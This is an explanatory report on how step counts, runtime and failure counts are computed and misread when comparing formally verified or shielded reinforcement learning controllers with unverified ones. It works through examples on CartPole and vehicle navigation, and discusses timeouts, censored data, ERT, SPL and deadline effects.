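# Steps, runtime and failure counts as measures of safe reinforcement learning controllers

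## What is a verified controller, and what do the three measures count?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, also called a policy, is a rule that picks an action based on the current state of a system, such as which way to push a cart or how hard to brake. During training, a program runs the controller many times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts it to increase a numerical reward. A high reward does not guarantee safety, and testing covers only the situations that come up, so some researchers use formal verification, which proves mathematically what a system can and cannot do. A verified controller is a controller, possibly with a safety component around it, for which someone has proved that a stated safety property holds in a model of the environment.

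Papers that compare a verified controller with an unverified one usually report how many steps an episode takes, how long it runs, and how many episodes enter an unsafe state. All three measures come from the same control loop, and this causes most of the mistakes that can be made in interpreting them.

### The control loop and the ways an episode ends

The loop runs in steps. At step $t$, the controller receives the state $s_t$ and outputs an action $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and produces a reward. An episode is one run of the loop from a start state until a stopping condition is met, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode.

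The simplest running example is CartPole, in which a cart on a track must keep a pole balanced upright. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right. Each of the four state values starts at a random number between −0.05 and 0.05, and every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the step limit is reached. The limit is 500 steps in the current version and 200 in the older one.

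The other example is a vehicle that must drive to a goal without hitting anything. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulate this vehicle among ten round obstacles in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*. The state holds the vehicle's position, speed and heading, and the action sets a driving or braking force and a rate of turn. The vehicle earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for a collision. On all other steps, it gains reward for progress, loses some for accelerating, and loses a fixed half point to discourage taking longer than necessary. An episode ends at the goal, at a collision or after 150 steps.

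If $G$ is the set of goal states, $U$ the set of unsafe states and $H$ the step limit, the length of an episode in such a task is

$$T = \min\{t : s_t \in G \ \text{ or } \ s_t \in U \ \text{ or } \ t = H\}.$$

An episode that reaches the step limit without arriving or entering an unsafe state is a timeout. Timeouts are easy to overlook because many papers report only successes and collisions. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot whose training episodes end on arrival, on collision or after 300 steps. With TD3, a standard learning algorithm with no safety constraint, the robot succeeded in 76.7% of episodes and collided in 15.0%. The remaining 8.3% must have been timeouts, and counting them as collisions would raise the collision rate to 23.3%.

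CartPole has no goal state, so an episode that lasts to the step limit is the best possible result. In a driving task, reaching the step limit means the vehicle got stuck or wandered.

### What "verified" can mean

A safety proof for a controller has four ingredients: a property, a model of the environment, a set of start states and a horizon, meaning the number of steps that the proof covers. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, write the claim as

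$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \forall t \le n : \ s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}.$$

In words, from every start state in $S_0$, the system is in a safe state at every step up to $n$. This condition depends on the model through $f$, which determines $s_t$. In their CartPole experiments, a state is safe if the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is within about 12 degrees of upright. $S_0$ is the full range of start states that the environment can draw, and $n$ is 200. A proof for 100 steps, or for half of those start states, would establish a weaker claim, although a paper could call the controller "verified" in either case.

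One way to get such a proof is to analyse the learned controller itself, before anyone deploys it. Reachability analysis does this by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach:

$$S_{i+1} = \{ f(s, \pi(s)) \mid s \in S_i \}.$$

Since $S_0$ contains infinitely many states, a program has to work with whole regions rather than individual states. König and colleagues use decision trees as controllers. Each tree chooses an action by comparing the state with a series of thresholds, which divide the state space into boxes with one action each. Their verifier takes the box of start states, cuts it along the tree's boundaries, moves each piece one step forward under its action, draws a new box around the result, and repeats. If every box stays inside the safe set through step $n$, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verified horizon is the last step before a box extends outside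 the safe set. The boxes can be slightly larger than the results they enclose, so an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, but a "safe" verdict is always a proof.

*Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) applies the same technique to a ground robot that starts anywhere in a circle of radius 0.7 and heads for a goal circle of radius 0.5. For several learned controllers, the reachable set overlapped an obstacle, so the analysis classed them as unsafe. A second analysis, run backwards, then identified the start states from which each controller was safe. A proof's coverage is the share of start states for which it holds, and it was zero for one of these controllers.

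The verified horizon can also be much shorter than the test episodes. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) proved that a lane-following controller was safe for 80 steps, then tested it in episodes of 500 steps. They saw no violations, but the tests are the only evidence of safety for the last 420 steps.

The other main approach adds a shield to a learned controller that has not itself been proved safe. The shield checks actions at runtime and blocks those it cannot show to be safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two arrangements. A post-shield sits between the controller and the environment and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, and each replacement counts as an intervention. A pre-shield acts earlier, giving the controller a list of safe actions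 to choose from. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a pre-shield, which applies a yes-or-no mask to the actions at every step.

Stolz and colleagues' vehicle has a post-shield. In outline, the shield computes which states could follow from a proposed action and accepts the action only if all of them are safe. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that passes. A fast vehicle can become unable to avoid a collision well before it hits anything, so a state counts as safe only if the distance to each obstacle is at least the braking distance towards it. The designer must then show that every safe state offers at least one action leading to another safe state. Looking one step ahead is then enough because, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it follows by induction that a system that starts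 in a provably safe state can stay safe until the episode ends.

A shield's proof therefore has the same four ingredients. The start states are those from which a safe action exists, and the horizon may be a fixed number of steps or unlimited. The proof also depends on the model. When Stolz and colleagues weakened the vehicle's brakes or made the vehicle heavier without changing the shield's settings, collisions occurred. Some shields offer only a probabilistic guarantee. Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that allow an action if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps is at most some small $\varepsilon$. This limits the risk of each decision, but the total risk over an episode with many risky decisions can exceed $\varepsilon$.

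Safety proofs of this kind usually don't cover whether the controller reaches its goal. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) reports a test on a modified version of MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With a shield, the number of fully safe training runs out of 30 rose from 9 to 30 for both learning algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other.

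A shield has to stay in place after deployment and runs its checks during the episode, so its computing time counts towards the runtime. Verification in advance adds nothing to the runtime, however long it takes. The median CartPole verification by König and colleagues took 180 seconds.

"Verified" sometimes means less than either of these. He et al. computed guaranteed bounds on the actions their network could output if its sensor readings were slightly off. They then simulated nine actions from within those bounds, each for one control interval, to see whether the robot would hit something. The best controller passed this check in 99.1% of the states they evaluated. They state that only the action bounds are formally guaranteed and that the collision check is a sampled test, so their controller is not verified by the definition above.

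### The three measures

Suppose someone runs a controller for $N$ episodes. Let episode $i$ last $T_i$ steps and take $R_i$ seconds, and let $s_t^{(i)}$ be its state at step $t$. The measures are then

$$\text{mean steps} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i, \qquad \text{mean runtime} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i,$$

$$\text{failures} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, s_t^{(i)} \in U \ \text{for some } t \le T_i \,\big].$$

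The bracketed term equals 1 if the episode enters an unsafe state at least once and 0 otherwise, so an episode with fifty unsafe steps counts the same as an episode with one. Dividing the count by $N$ gives the failure rate. Runtime is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step, so anything that changes the length of episodes also changes the runtime.

The measures can give quite different impressions of the same controller. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained a CartPole controller that kept the pole up for 193 of 200 steps on average, yet 215 of 2,200 sampled episodes, nearly one in ten, were unsafe. An episode counted as unsafe only if the cart left the track. A fallen pole ended the episode but did not count as a violation. A broader definition would have included those episodes too.

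All three measures depend on which start states the evaluation draws. If neither the controller nor the environment involves chance, the start state determines the rest of the episode, and the failure count is the number of draws that lead to failure. One of the CartPole controllers of König and colleagues failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes would have 0.00012 failures on average, so its failure count would almost certainly be zero, even though every episode started from one of those 12 states would fail.

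Papers choose their start states differently. Stolz and colleagues place the vehicle, the goal and the obstacles at random for each episode, while He and colleagues evaluate on ten fixed pairs of start and goal. Even in CartPole, users can change the range of start values, so two papers that name the same benchmark may have run different tests.

The rule that ends an episode also affects the step and failure counts. Suppose a controller drives ten episodes with a limit of 150 steps. Eight reach the goal in 60 steps each, one crashes at step 10, and one times out. The mean is 64 steps, with one failure. If the limit were 300 and the vehicle that timed out stayed stuck, the mean would be 79 for the same controller. In CartPole, the limit can change the failure count too, because a pole that falls at step 300 is a failure under the 500-step limit but is not counted under the 200-step one.

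Whether a high number of steps is good depends on the task. Under CartPole's default reward, the score is the number of steps survived. Failures lower the average, so steps and safety tend to rise and fall together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a CartPole return of 200 and a safety probability of 1.000 for its shielded controllers. PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises unsafe behaviour in training without proving that the controller is safe, has 188 and 0.910. Farama Foundation also documents an optional CartPole setting that gives 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the last, so the return doesn't count steps.

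In a driving task, fewer steps are better if the vehicle arrives, but a safer controller may well need more. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a windy grid of buildings. Without a shield, it learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap. With a shield that allowed no risk, it learned to fly around the building, the longest route in any of their tests. A crash cuts an episode short and so lowers the average step count, which can make a dangerous controller look fast unless researchers score unfinished episodes separately.

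## What does the average number of steps show when some episodes fail?

In a hypothetical test, two controllers each drive a vehicle towards a goal in 100 episodes, with a limit of 200 steps per episode. Controller A, which is unverified, reaches the goal in 90 episodes, taking 50 steps on average, and crashes at step 10 in the other ten. Controller B, which is verified, reaches the goal in 98 episodes, taking 60 steps on average, and times out in the other two. Either controller can have the lower average number of steps, depending on how the researchers treat the 12 episodes that did not end at the goal.

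### Three ways to average the same episodes

The simplest average covers every episode. A used 90 × 50 + 10 × 10 = 4,600 steps, or 46 per episode. B used 98 × 60 + 2 × 200 = 6,280 steps, or 62.8 per episode. A's average is below the 50 steps it needs for a successful trip because its crashes end episodes early. If A crashed at step 10 in twenty episodes instead of ten, its average would fall to 42, which would look like an improvement.

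Researchers can instead average over the successes alone, or charge every unsuccessful episode the full step limit. If $S$ is the set of successful episodes, $N_S$ their number and $H$ the step limit, the three averages are

$$\bar T_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i, \qquad \bar T_{\text{succ}} = \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{i \in S} T_i, \qquad \bar T_{\text{charged}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} T_i + (N - N_S)\,H\Big).$$

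| Average number of steps | A (unverified) | B (verified) |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 46 | 62.8 |
| Successes only | 50 | 60 |
| Non-successes charged 200 steps | 65 | 62.8 |

Only the last row puts B ahead, and that result depends on the step limit. For a limit of $H$ steps, A's charged average is $45 + 0.1H$ and B's is $58.8 + 0.02H$, so B comes out ahead only if $H$ is above 172.5. With a limit of 150, A would have the lower average, 60 against 61.8, even if every successful trip stayed the same. The step limit therefore sets the penalty for a crash, which is not its purpose, and a harmless timeout gets the same penalty.

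*One Ocean, Many Tasks* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports average times for a benchmark of simulated marine robots, counting each failure as the full time limit. One experiment tested eight planners on three tasks in strong currents, with 40 episodes per task. A hand-written planner succeeded in 65.8% of episodes and averaged 776.8 seconds, while the least successful planner, built on a language model, succeeded in 30.8% and averaged 1,156.4 seconds. A higher success rate did not always come with a shorter average time, however. Another language-model planner succeeded slightly more often than a controller trained to imitate the hand-written one (47.5% against 45.0%) but had a much longer average time (1,077.2 seconds against 921.6). The paper's success rates are useful alongside these averages, because the averages alone don't show how much of a difference comes from slow trips and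 how much from failed ones.

Recording a fixed number of steps for failed episodes can conceal a lot, as a 2023 study shows. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues trained agents to cross a slippery bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. Each move had a 4% chance of slipping in another direction, episodes ended after at most 400 steps, and the shortest possible crossing took 22. Their method estimates the risk of each action and rules out those above a chosen threshold, but the estimate is approximate, so the agents are not verified controllers. According to the text, the plots of steps per episode show 400 when an agent never crossed, although the captions say the plots cover only episodes in which it did.

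In these experiments, a value of 400 can mean either that an agent timed out or that it entered an unsafe state. With accurate prior knowledge of the slipping and a risk threshold of 1%, an agent crossed in 407.4 of 500 training episodes on average, entered an unsafe state in 14.4, and timed out in 78.2, so about 84% of its unsuccessful episodes were timeouts. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm with no such safeguard, crossed in 414.6 of 1,500 episodes and entered an unsafe state in 990.5, so about 91% of its unsuccessful episodes were unsafe. Averaging the curves over ten agents makes the results even harder to interpret. If nine agents cross in 22 steps and the tenth gets 400, the plotted average is 59.8, which looks like a slow crossing even though no agent took that many steps to cross.

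The safeguard caused some of the timeouts. Agents that started with no knowledge of the slipping, and with the same 1% threshold, judged every action too risky as soon as they saw an unsafe square. They then picked an action at random. One agent picked "stay", came to no harm, and so kept choosing it in that square until it slipped off. With this setting, about 576 of 1,500 episodes ended as timeouts.

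### Which episodes are left in a success-only average

Averaging over only the successful episodes is common in robot navigation. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) defines navigation time this way for a robot with 50 seconds to get through a crowd, and *GaussFly* (2026) averages steps the same way for controllers that steer by camera images. This keeps crashes from lowering the average. But the averages of two controllers then cover different episodes, and a controller that fails on the hard starts is averaged over only the easy ones.

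This selection could explain the whole gap between A and B. Suppose both ran from the same 100 start states, and A crashed on the ten hardest, where a cluster of obstacles blocks the way. B drives around the cluster, taking 150 steps each time. B's other 88 successes then average (5,880 − 1,500) / 88 = 49.8 steps. If A's trips from those 88 starts are typical of its successes, they average 50 steps. B would then be no slower than A on the trips that both complete, and its success-only average would be higher because it also completes the long ones.

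The remedy is to compare the controllers only on starts that both solve. If $C = S_A \cap S_B$ is the set of those starts, the average difference is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\big(T_i^{B} - T_i^{A}\big).$$

This comparison requires running both controllers from the same starts, so researchers need to save the starts or the random seeds that generate them. If the environment involves chance, they also need several runs per start, because a controller that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt.

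The set of episodes in which both controllers succeed can be small. In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested controllers for a quadrotor drone over 1,560 episodes in cluttered scenes that did not appear in training. Their own controller reached the goal in 96.3% of episodes and collided in 3.6%. AirDreamer, an earlier method with the same amount of training, reached the goal in 59.6% and collided in 28.8%. In the other 11.6% of AirDreamer's episodes, the drone ran out of time or left the permitted range of heights. A comparison of flight times on shared successes could cover at most about 60% of the episodes, and it would leave out those in which only one controller succeeded. It would show which controller is faster when both succeed, but only the success and collision rates describe the other episodes.

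### Timeouts as censored observations

When B's vehicle times out, the researchers learn that it needed more than 200 steps, if it was ever going to arrive. Statisticians call this a censored observation, which gives a bound on the value but not the value itself. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe the same situation in *COCO*, their guide to comparing numerical optimisers, which are programs that search for the best solution to a problem. A run that stops before reaching its target gives only a lower bound on the time it needs, and one remedy they mention is to let it run longer.

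Recording 200 steps for a timeout treats a lower bound as a measurement. If B's two vehicles would have arrived at step 210, its average with a longer limit would be 63. If they were permanently stuck, the average would keep rising with the limit. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) sets the time to infinity when an optimiser misses its target. This avoids making up a finite time for a failed run, but it makes an ordinary average useless.

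Crashes need different treatment because a vehicle that crashed at step 10 would never have arrived, however long the episode ran. Standard methods for censored data assume that the event of interest could still happen after observation stops, which is false for crashes entered as censored arrivals.

In CartPole, the censored episodes are the best ones, because the pole is still up when the count stops. Some control studies instead count the steps until a system reaches a steady state, so the censored runs are the ones that never reach it.

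Plotting the distribution avoids having to invent a number for unsuccessful episodes. For each step $t$, the curve gives the share of all episodes that have reached the goal by then:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\, i \in S : T_i \le t \,\}\big|.$$

Hansen and colleagues recommend such curves and keep the unsuccessful runs in the denominator, so each curve levels off at the success rate. A's curve would end at 0.90 and B's at 0.98. If most trips take close to the average time, A's curve rises first and B's overtakes it around step 60. Someone who needs the vehicle to arrive within 55 steps would prefer A on this evidence, leaving aside the harm from crashes, and someone who can wait 100 steps would prefer B. A second curve for the share of episodes that have crashed by step $t$ would show A reaching 0.10 at step 10 and B staying at zero. Subtracting a controller's two curves from 1 gives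 the share of vehicles still driving or stuck at each step.

The curve also shows how the lengths of successful trips vary, which an average hides. B's average of 60 could come from 98 trips of about 60 steps each, or from 88 trips of about 50 and ten of 150. This difference matters to someone studying how a shield affects trip length, because in the first case every trip is a little longer, while in the second most are no longer and a few involve a long detour. Hansen and colleagues warn that a problem much harder than the others dominates the average.

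### Single scores that combine steps and success

Many researchers want one number that reflects both speed and reliability. In optimisation benchmarking, the usual choice is the expected running time, which divides the steps used in all runs by the number of successes:

$$\text{ERT} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}{N_S} = \bar T_{\text{succ}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar T_{\text{fail}},$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $\bar T_{\text{fail}}$ is the average length of an unsuccessful run. The right-hand side explains the name. If someone restarts the program after every unsuccessful run, there are on average $(1-p)/p$ such runs before the first success, and ERT is the expected total. The score allows comparisons between programs with very different success rates, though it is undefined if no run succeeds. It is still in use: *A practical guide to implementing zero-order-hold interplanetary trajectory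 legs* (2026) applies it to 128 runs of a program that plans spacecraft trajectories and counts the full cost of the unsuccessful runs.

The score works well for optimisers because a failed run only wastes computing time. For A and B it gives 4,600 / 90 = 51.1 and 6,280 / 98 = 64.1, so A wins clearly. A would still win if it crashed in half of its episodes, with a score of 50 + 10 = 60, because an early crash adds very few steps. The formula also assumes that a new attempt can start straight away, which is true in a simulator but not for a real vehicle that has just crashed.

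Restarting may not help even in the simulator. Hansen and colleagues note that simulated restarts assume the same distribution of running times for every version of a problem. Where the start state determines the whole episode, a vehicle that crashes from a certain start will crash from it every time. A restart can then succeed only from a different start state, which leaves the original problem unsolved.

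Someone who wants to keep the formula could add a penalty of $K$ steps for each crash. B would then rank ahead of A if $K$ were above about 117. The size of the penalty would still be a judgment, but readers could see it, and it would be separate from the step limit.

Robot navigation has its own combined score. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

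$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\Big).$$

The sum covers only the successful episodes, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches the goal by the shortest path in every episode scores 1. The ratio makes long and short trips count equally. Unsuccessful episodes score zero, so an early crash can't improve the score, though it can improve a plain average of steps.

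Success weighted by path length (SPL) can give different behaviour the same score. In examples by Anderson and colleagues, a robot that takes the shortest route in half its episodes and fails in the rest scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. If the first robot's failures are crashes, few people would call the two equally good. SPL also scores a crash and a timeout alike, as zero.

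Suppose that the shortest path for both A and B is always 45 metres, that the vehicle covers one metre per step, and that every successful trip takes the average number of steps. A then scores 0.9 × 45/50 = 0.81 and B scores 0.98 × 45/60 = 0.735. B would have to shorten its trips to about 54 steps to match A's score. The shortest path may also pass closer to an obstacle than a shield allows. A shielded vehicle that takes the shortest route its shield permits would then still score below 1 and look inefficient.

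SPL has other known faults. It measures distance, so a robot that stops to let someone pass keeps the same score, however long it waits. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) makes this criticism and adds that SPL favours tight turns around obstacles, even where a wider and smoother route would be faster. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that a robot that stops just outside the goal area scores zero, which makes the average noisy, and that a small deviation lowers the score more on a short route than on a long one. Scores from datasets with different route lengths are therefore not comparable.

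Researchers still use SPL. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric, and *TANGO* (2026) reports it for a humanoid robot, with a separate collision rate for cluttered rooms. *CeRLP* (2026) uses a robot navigation competition's score, which compares the actual time with the time for an optimal path, and lists success, collision and timeout rates separately. This is in keeping with the original proposal, in which Anderson and colleagues recommended SPL as the primary measure but also encouraged researchers to report contacts with obstacles and the distribution of the path ratios.

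### When the step count and safety come apart

Even a carefully computed step count may carry no information about safety. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) compared 1,000 agents trained with ordinary Q-learning and 1,000 trained with a version that permanently removes an action once the agent has learned that it can lead to damage. The agents had to reach a goal in a small maze where touching a wall was unsafe. The fastest route ran through a narrow corridor, where two of the four possible moves hit a wall. Throughout training, the two groups needed similar numbers of steps to reach the goal, but the number of wall hits levelled off for the modified agents and kept rising for the others.

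Part of the explanation is how the experiment counted steps. After hitting a wall, an agent continued from the square it had just left, and the count ran from the start of the maze to the goal, with a reset after 100 steps. A collision therefore added very little to the count and did not end the trip. The experiment also compared the agents during training, when they made random exploratory moves 10% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning kept hitting walls through these moves, even where it had already learned that they were bad. The same agents might hit far fewer walls with exploration switched off.

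A falling step count can also be a warning sign. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, trained a small wheeled robot to reach targets without a map. They checked rules such as "if there is an obstacle close on the left and another in front, turn right". Each rule applies to a region of possible sensor readings, and the safe rate is the share of that region in which the controller obeys the rule:

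$$\text{safe rate} = \frac{\text{volume of the region where the rule holds}}{\text{volume of the whole region}}.$$

To estimate it, their program divides the region into small boxes, runs the neural network on sample points from each box, and compares the ranges of the outputs. The samples can miss extreme values, so the result is not a proof. In one test, the true range of an output was 0.0091 wide, and their method found 0.0063. A formal tool, which must never underestimate the range, gave a width of 11 for the same region before subdividing it.

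The researchers repeated the training five times with different random seeds. After the robot had succeeded reliably for a long time, the safe rate dropped. They noticed that around training epoch 25,000 the network was learning shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. The robot moved at a constant forward speed, so shorter paths took less time, and anyone looking only at success and speed would have seen an improvement. The safe rate has limits too. It is not the probability of a violation, because it gives every sensor reading in the region equal weight, although some occur far more often than others. It was also high at the start of training, when the robot barely moved.

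More recently, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, reported timeouts and collisions separately. They tested a service robot among simulated pedestrians in 30,000 episodes and let every episode run to its end. When many simulations run in parallel, stopping them all at a fixed moment leaves out unfinished episodes and so favours short ones, including early crashes. The robot timed out in fewer than 0.5% of episodes at every crowd size, but its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% with five people to 17.4% with ten. In training, a timeout carried the same 50-point penalty as a collision, so the robot had little reason to wait when the way was blocked. The charged average for A and B has the same flaw, but in *TASC* the equal penalty shaped the robot's behaviour as well as its score.

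*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) lets an episode continue after the robot touches an obstacle and counts the control steps spent in contact, so a collision doesn't automatically shorten the trip. The benchmark reports success and collision-free success as separate rates. An episode that misses the goal never counts as a collision-free success, even if the robot hits nothing. B would score 98% on collision-free success, and the other 2% would be episodes in which the vehicle hit nothing but missed the goal.

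## What does runtime per episode measure?

Papers on reinforcement learning use "runtime" for at least four quantities: simulated time, wall-clock time per episode, computing time per decision, and offline time. A controller can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

Simulated time is the time that passes for the simulated vehicle or pole. It equals the number of steps multiplied by the length of a step, and does not depend on the computer's speed. Step lengths vary even between versions of the same task. *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates CartPole in steps of 0.1 seconds, so balancing the pole for 10 seconds takes 100 steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verification programs with a CartPole task in which the controller acts every 0.02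 seconds, so the same 10 seconds take 500 steps.

Wall-clock time per episode is the real time a program takes to run the episode. Computing time per decision covers only choosing an action, which means running the policy and the shield, if there is one. Offline time is the time spent training, building a shield and completing a proof before deployment.

The mean runtime defined earlier is an average of wall-clock times. For episode $i$, with $T_i$ steps, the wall-clock time is

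$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\Big(c_t^{\text{policy}} + c_t^{\text{shield}} + c_t^{\text{sim}}\Big),$$

where the three terms are the times that the policy, the shield and the simulator take at step $t$. A real vehicle has no simulator term. Its controller acts at fixed intervals, so 100 steps at intervals of 50 milliseconds take 5 seconds, however quickly the processor finishes each decision.

### How 5% per step becomes 26% per episode

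Suppose a vehicle with an unshielded controller reaches its goal in 100 steps, each taking 1.00 millisecond (ms) of wall-clock time. With a shield, the vehicle takes a longer route of 120 steps, at 1.05 ms each. Runtime per episode rises by 26%, from 100 ms to 126 ms, although the shield adds only 5% to the time per step, because the episode also has 20% more steps (1.20 × 1.05 = 1.26).

The shield's own computing accounts for 6 ms of the extra 26 ms, and the 20 additional steps account for the other 20 ms. Faster shield software could therefore remove at most 6 ms. A reader who sees only the 26% increase might attribute it to the software, although most of it comes from the additional steps.

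If the unshielded vehicle crashes at step 10, its episode takes only 10 ms and looks like the fastest. If this happens in 20 of 100 episodes, the unshielded mean falls to 82 ms, and the shielded controller appears 54% slower instead of 26%. Comparing only the start states that both controllers solve removes this effect, as it does for steps.

The 5% also depends on the simulator. Suppose the simulator takes 0.90 ms of the original 1.00 ms and the policy takes 0.10 ms. The shield's 0.05 ms then adds 50% to the computing time per decision. If a faster simulator took 0.01 ms per step, the same shield would add 45% to the runtime of each step and 75% to the runtime of the episode.

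| Quantity | Unshielded | Shielded | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time, with steps of 50 ms | 5 s | 6 s | 20% |
| Wall-clock time per episode, slow simulator | 100 ms | 126 ms | 26% |
| Wall-clock time per episode, fast simulator | 11 ms | 19.2 ms | 75% |
| Computing time per decision | 0.10 ms | 0.15 ms | 50% |

All four rows describe the same controller and the same shield. Almost any shield's overhead looks small when the simulator is slow, so an overhead figure means little unless the paper explains what the original runtime included. This report covers measured overheads later, along with how often shields intervene.

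### Deadlines and the slowest decision

A controller on a real machine has to finish each decision before the next action is due. Suppose the deadline is 10 ms. One controller takes 4 ms for every decision. Another takes 1 ms for 99 decisions out of 100 and 50 ms for the other, for a mean of 1.49 ms. The second controller is more than twice as fast on average, but it misses the deadline on 1% of its decisions. If the slow decisions come at random, about 63% of 100-step episodes ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) have at least one missed deadline.

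The effect of a missed deadline depends on the machine. For example, if a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second keeps applying its last action while it waits for the next one, it travels one metre during a 50 ms decision.

A shield like the one on Stolz and colleagues' vehicle has to search for a substitute whenever it rejects an action. This extra work may slow decisions when the policy proposes something unsafe, which is when a late answer could do the most harm.

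Ordinary simulators pause the vehicle while the controller computes its next action. A 50 ms decision makes the program run longer, but the failure count leaves out any crash that the delay would cause on the road. The proofs described so far also leave out late decisions, because in their models every action arrives in time for its step.

When there is a deadline, the slowest decision matters more than the mean. A rare state that did not come up in testing could take longer than any decision measured. This is less of a problem for a controller that does the same amount of arithmetic at every step, because its decision times vary much less.

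### A comparison that reports the quantities separately

Lu and colleagues' controller has this property. They started from model predictive control (MPC), a standard method in which the controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again. Each plan is the solution of an optimisation problem, and the solver needs more iterations in some states than in others. Lu and colleagues kept the form of the problem, used reinforcement learning to choose its parameters, and ran the solver for exactly ten iterations per decision.

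They tested two sizes of this learned controller against MPC and an ordinary neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks included CartPole and a system of four connected water tanks. Every controller ran 10,000 trials per task with the same start states and targets, which allows the comparison on shared starts that the previous section recommended. The failure percentage is the share of trials that ended early because the system left its permitted range. The cost combines the distance from the target with the control effort, averaged over steps, and lower is better. Computing is the number of arithmetic operations per step, given as a median for MPC.

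| Controller | Tanks: failures | Tanks: cost | Tanks: operations | CartPole: failures | CartPole: cost | CartPole: operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, 16 steps ahead, hand-tuned | 3.22% | 224.8 | 26 million | 4.74% | 0.30 | 51 million |
| Neural network | 0.03% | 266.7 | 23,000 | 3.23% | 0.57 | 87,000 |
| Learned controller, small | 0.18% | 272.5 | 14,000 | 3.49% | 0.76 | 14,000 |
| Learned controller, large | 0.13% | 227.3 | 208,000 | 4.11% | 0.44 | 208,000 |

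Of these four controllers, the neural network fails least often on both tasks, MPC has the lowest cost, and the small learned controller needs the least computation. On the tanks, the large learned controller nearly matches MPC's cost with less than a hundredth of the operations. A reader who saw only runtimes would rank the small controller first without knowing that it has the highest cost on both tasks.

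The operation counts also show how much MPC's computation varies between decisions. On the tanks, its most demanding decision took about 75 million operations, nearly three times the median. On CartPole, a version without the hand-tuned part of its cost function had a median of 3.9 million operations and a maximum of about 51 million, 13 times as many. That version failed in 46.86% of trials, yet its average cost was 0.34, lower than the neural network's 0.57. The average only covers the time before a trial fails, so early failures can lower it, just as they can lower a step count.

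Operation counts don't depend on the machine, but they don't show how long a decision takes, because some computations run in parallel far better than others. In a second experiment, with random disturbances to the tanks, Lu and colleagues measured the time per step. The tuned MPC took a median of 0.25 seconds and had a failure rate of 82.6%. A version that plans for several scenarios at once had a lower failure rate, 16.4%, but took a median of 5.21 seconds and about 23 seconds for its slowest decision. The neural network took 0.001 seconds and had a failure rate of 1.3%, while the large learned controller took 0.002 seconds and had a failure rate of 1.4%.

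These times do not support a claim that the learned controller is 125 times as fast as the tuned MPC. Lu and colleagues timed the two learned types in batches on a graphics card, but timed MPC one problem at a time on a single processor core. They disclose this and warn that running the tests in parallel may have added to the times. Batching alone can greatly change a result. If a graphics card makes 1,000 decisions together in 2 ms, dividing gives 0.002 ms per decision, but a vehicle that needs one decision may still have to wait close to 2 ms. Runtimes from different papers usually involve different processors, batch sizes and simulators, so the differences in a table comparing them may come more from the equipment than from the controllers.

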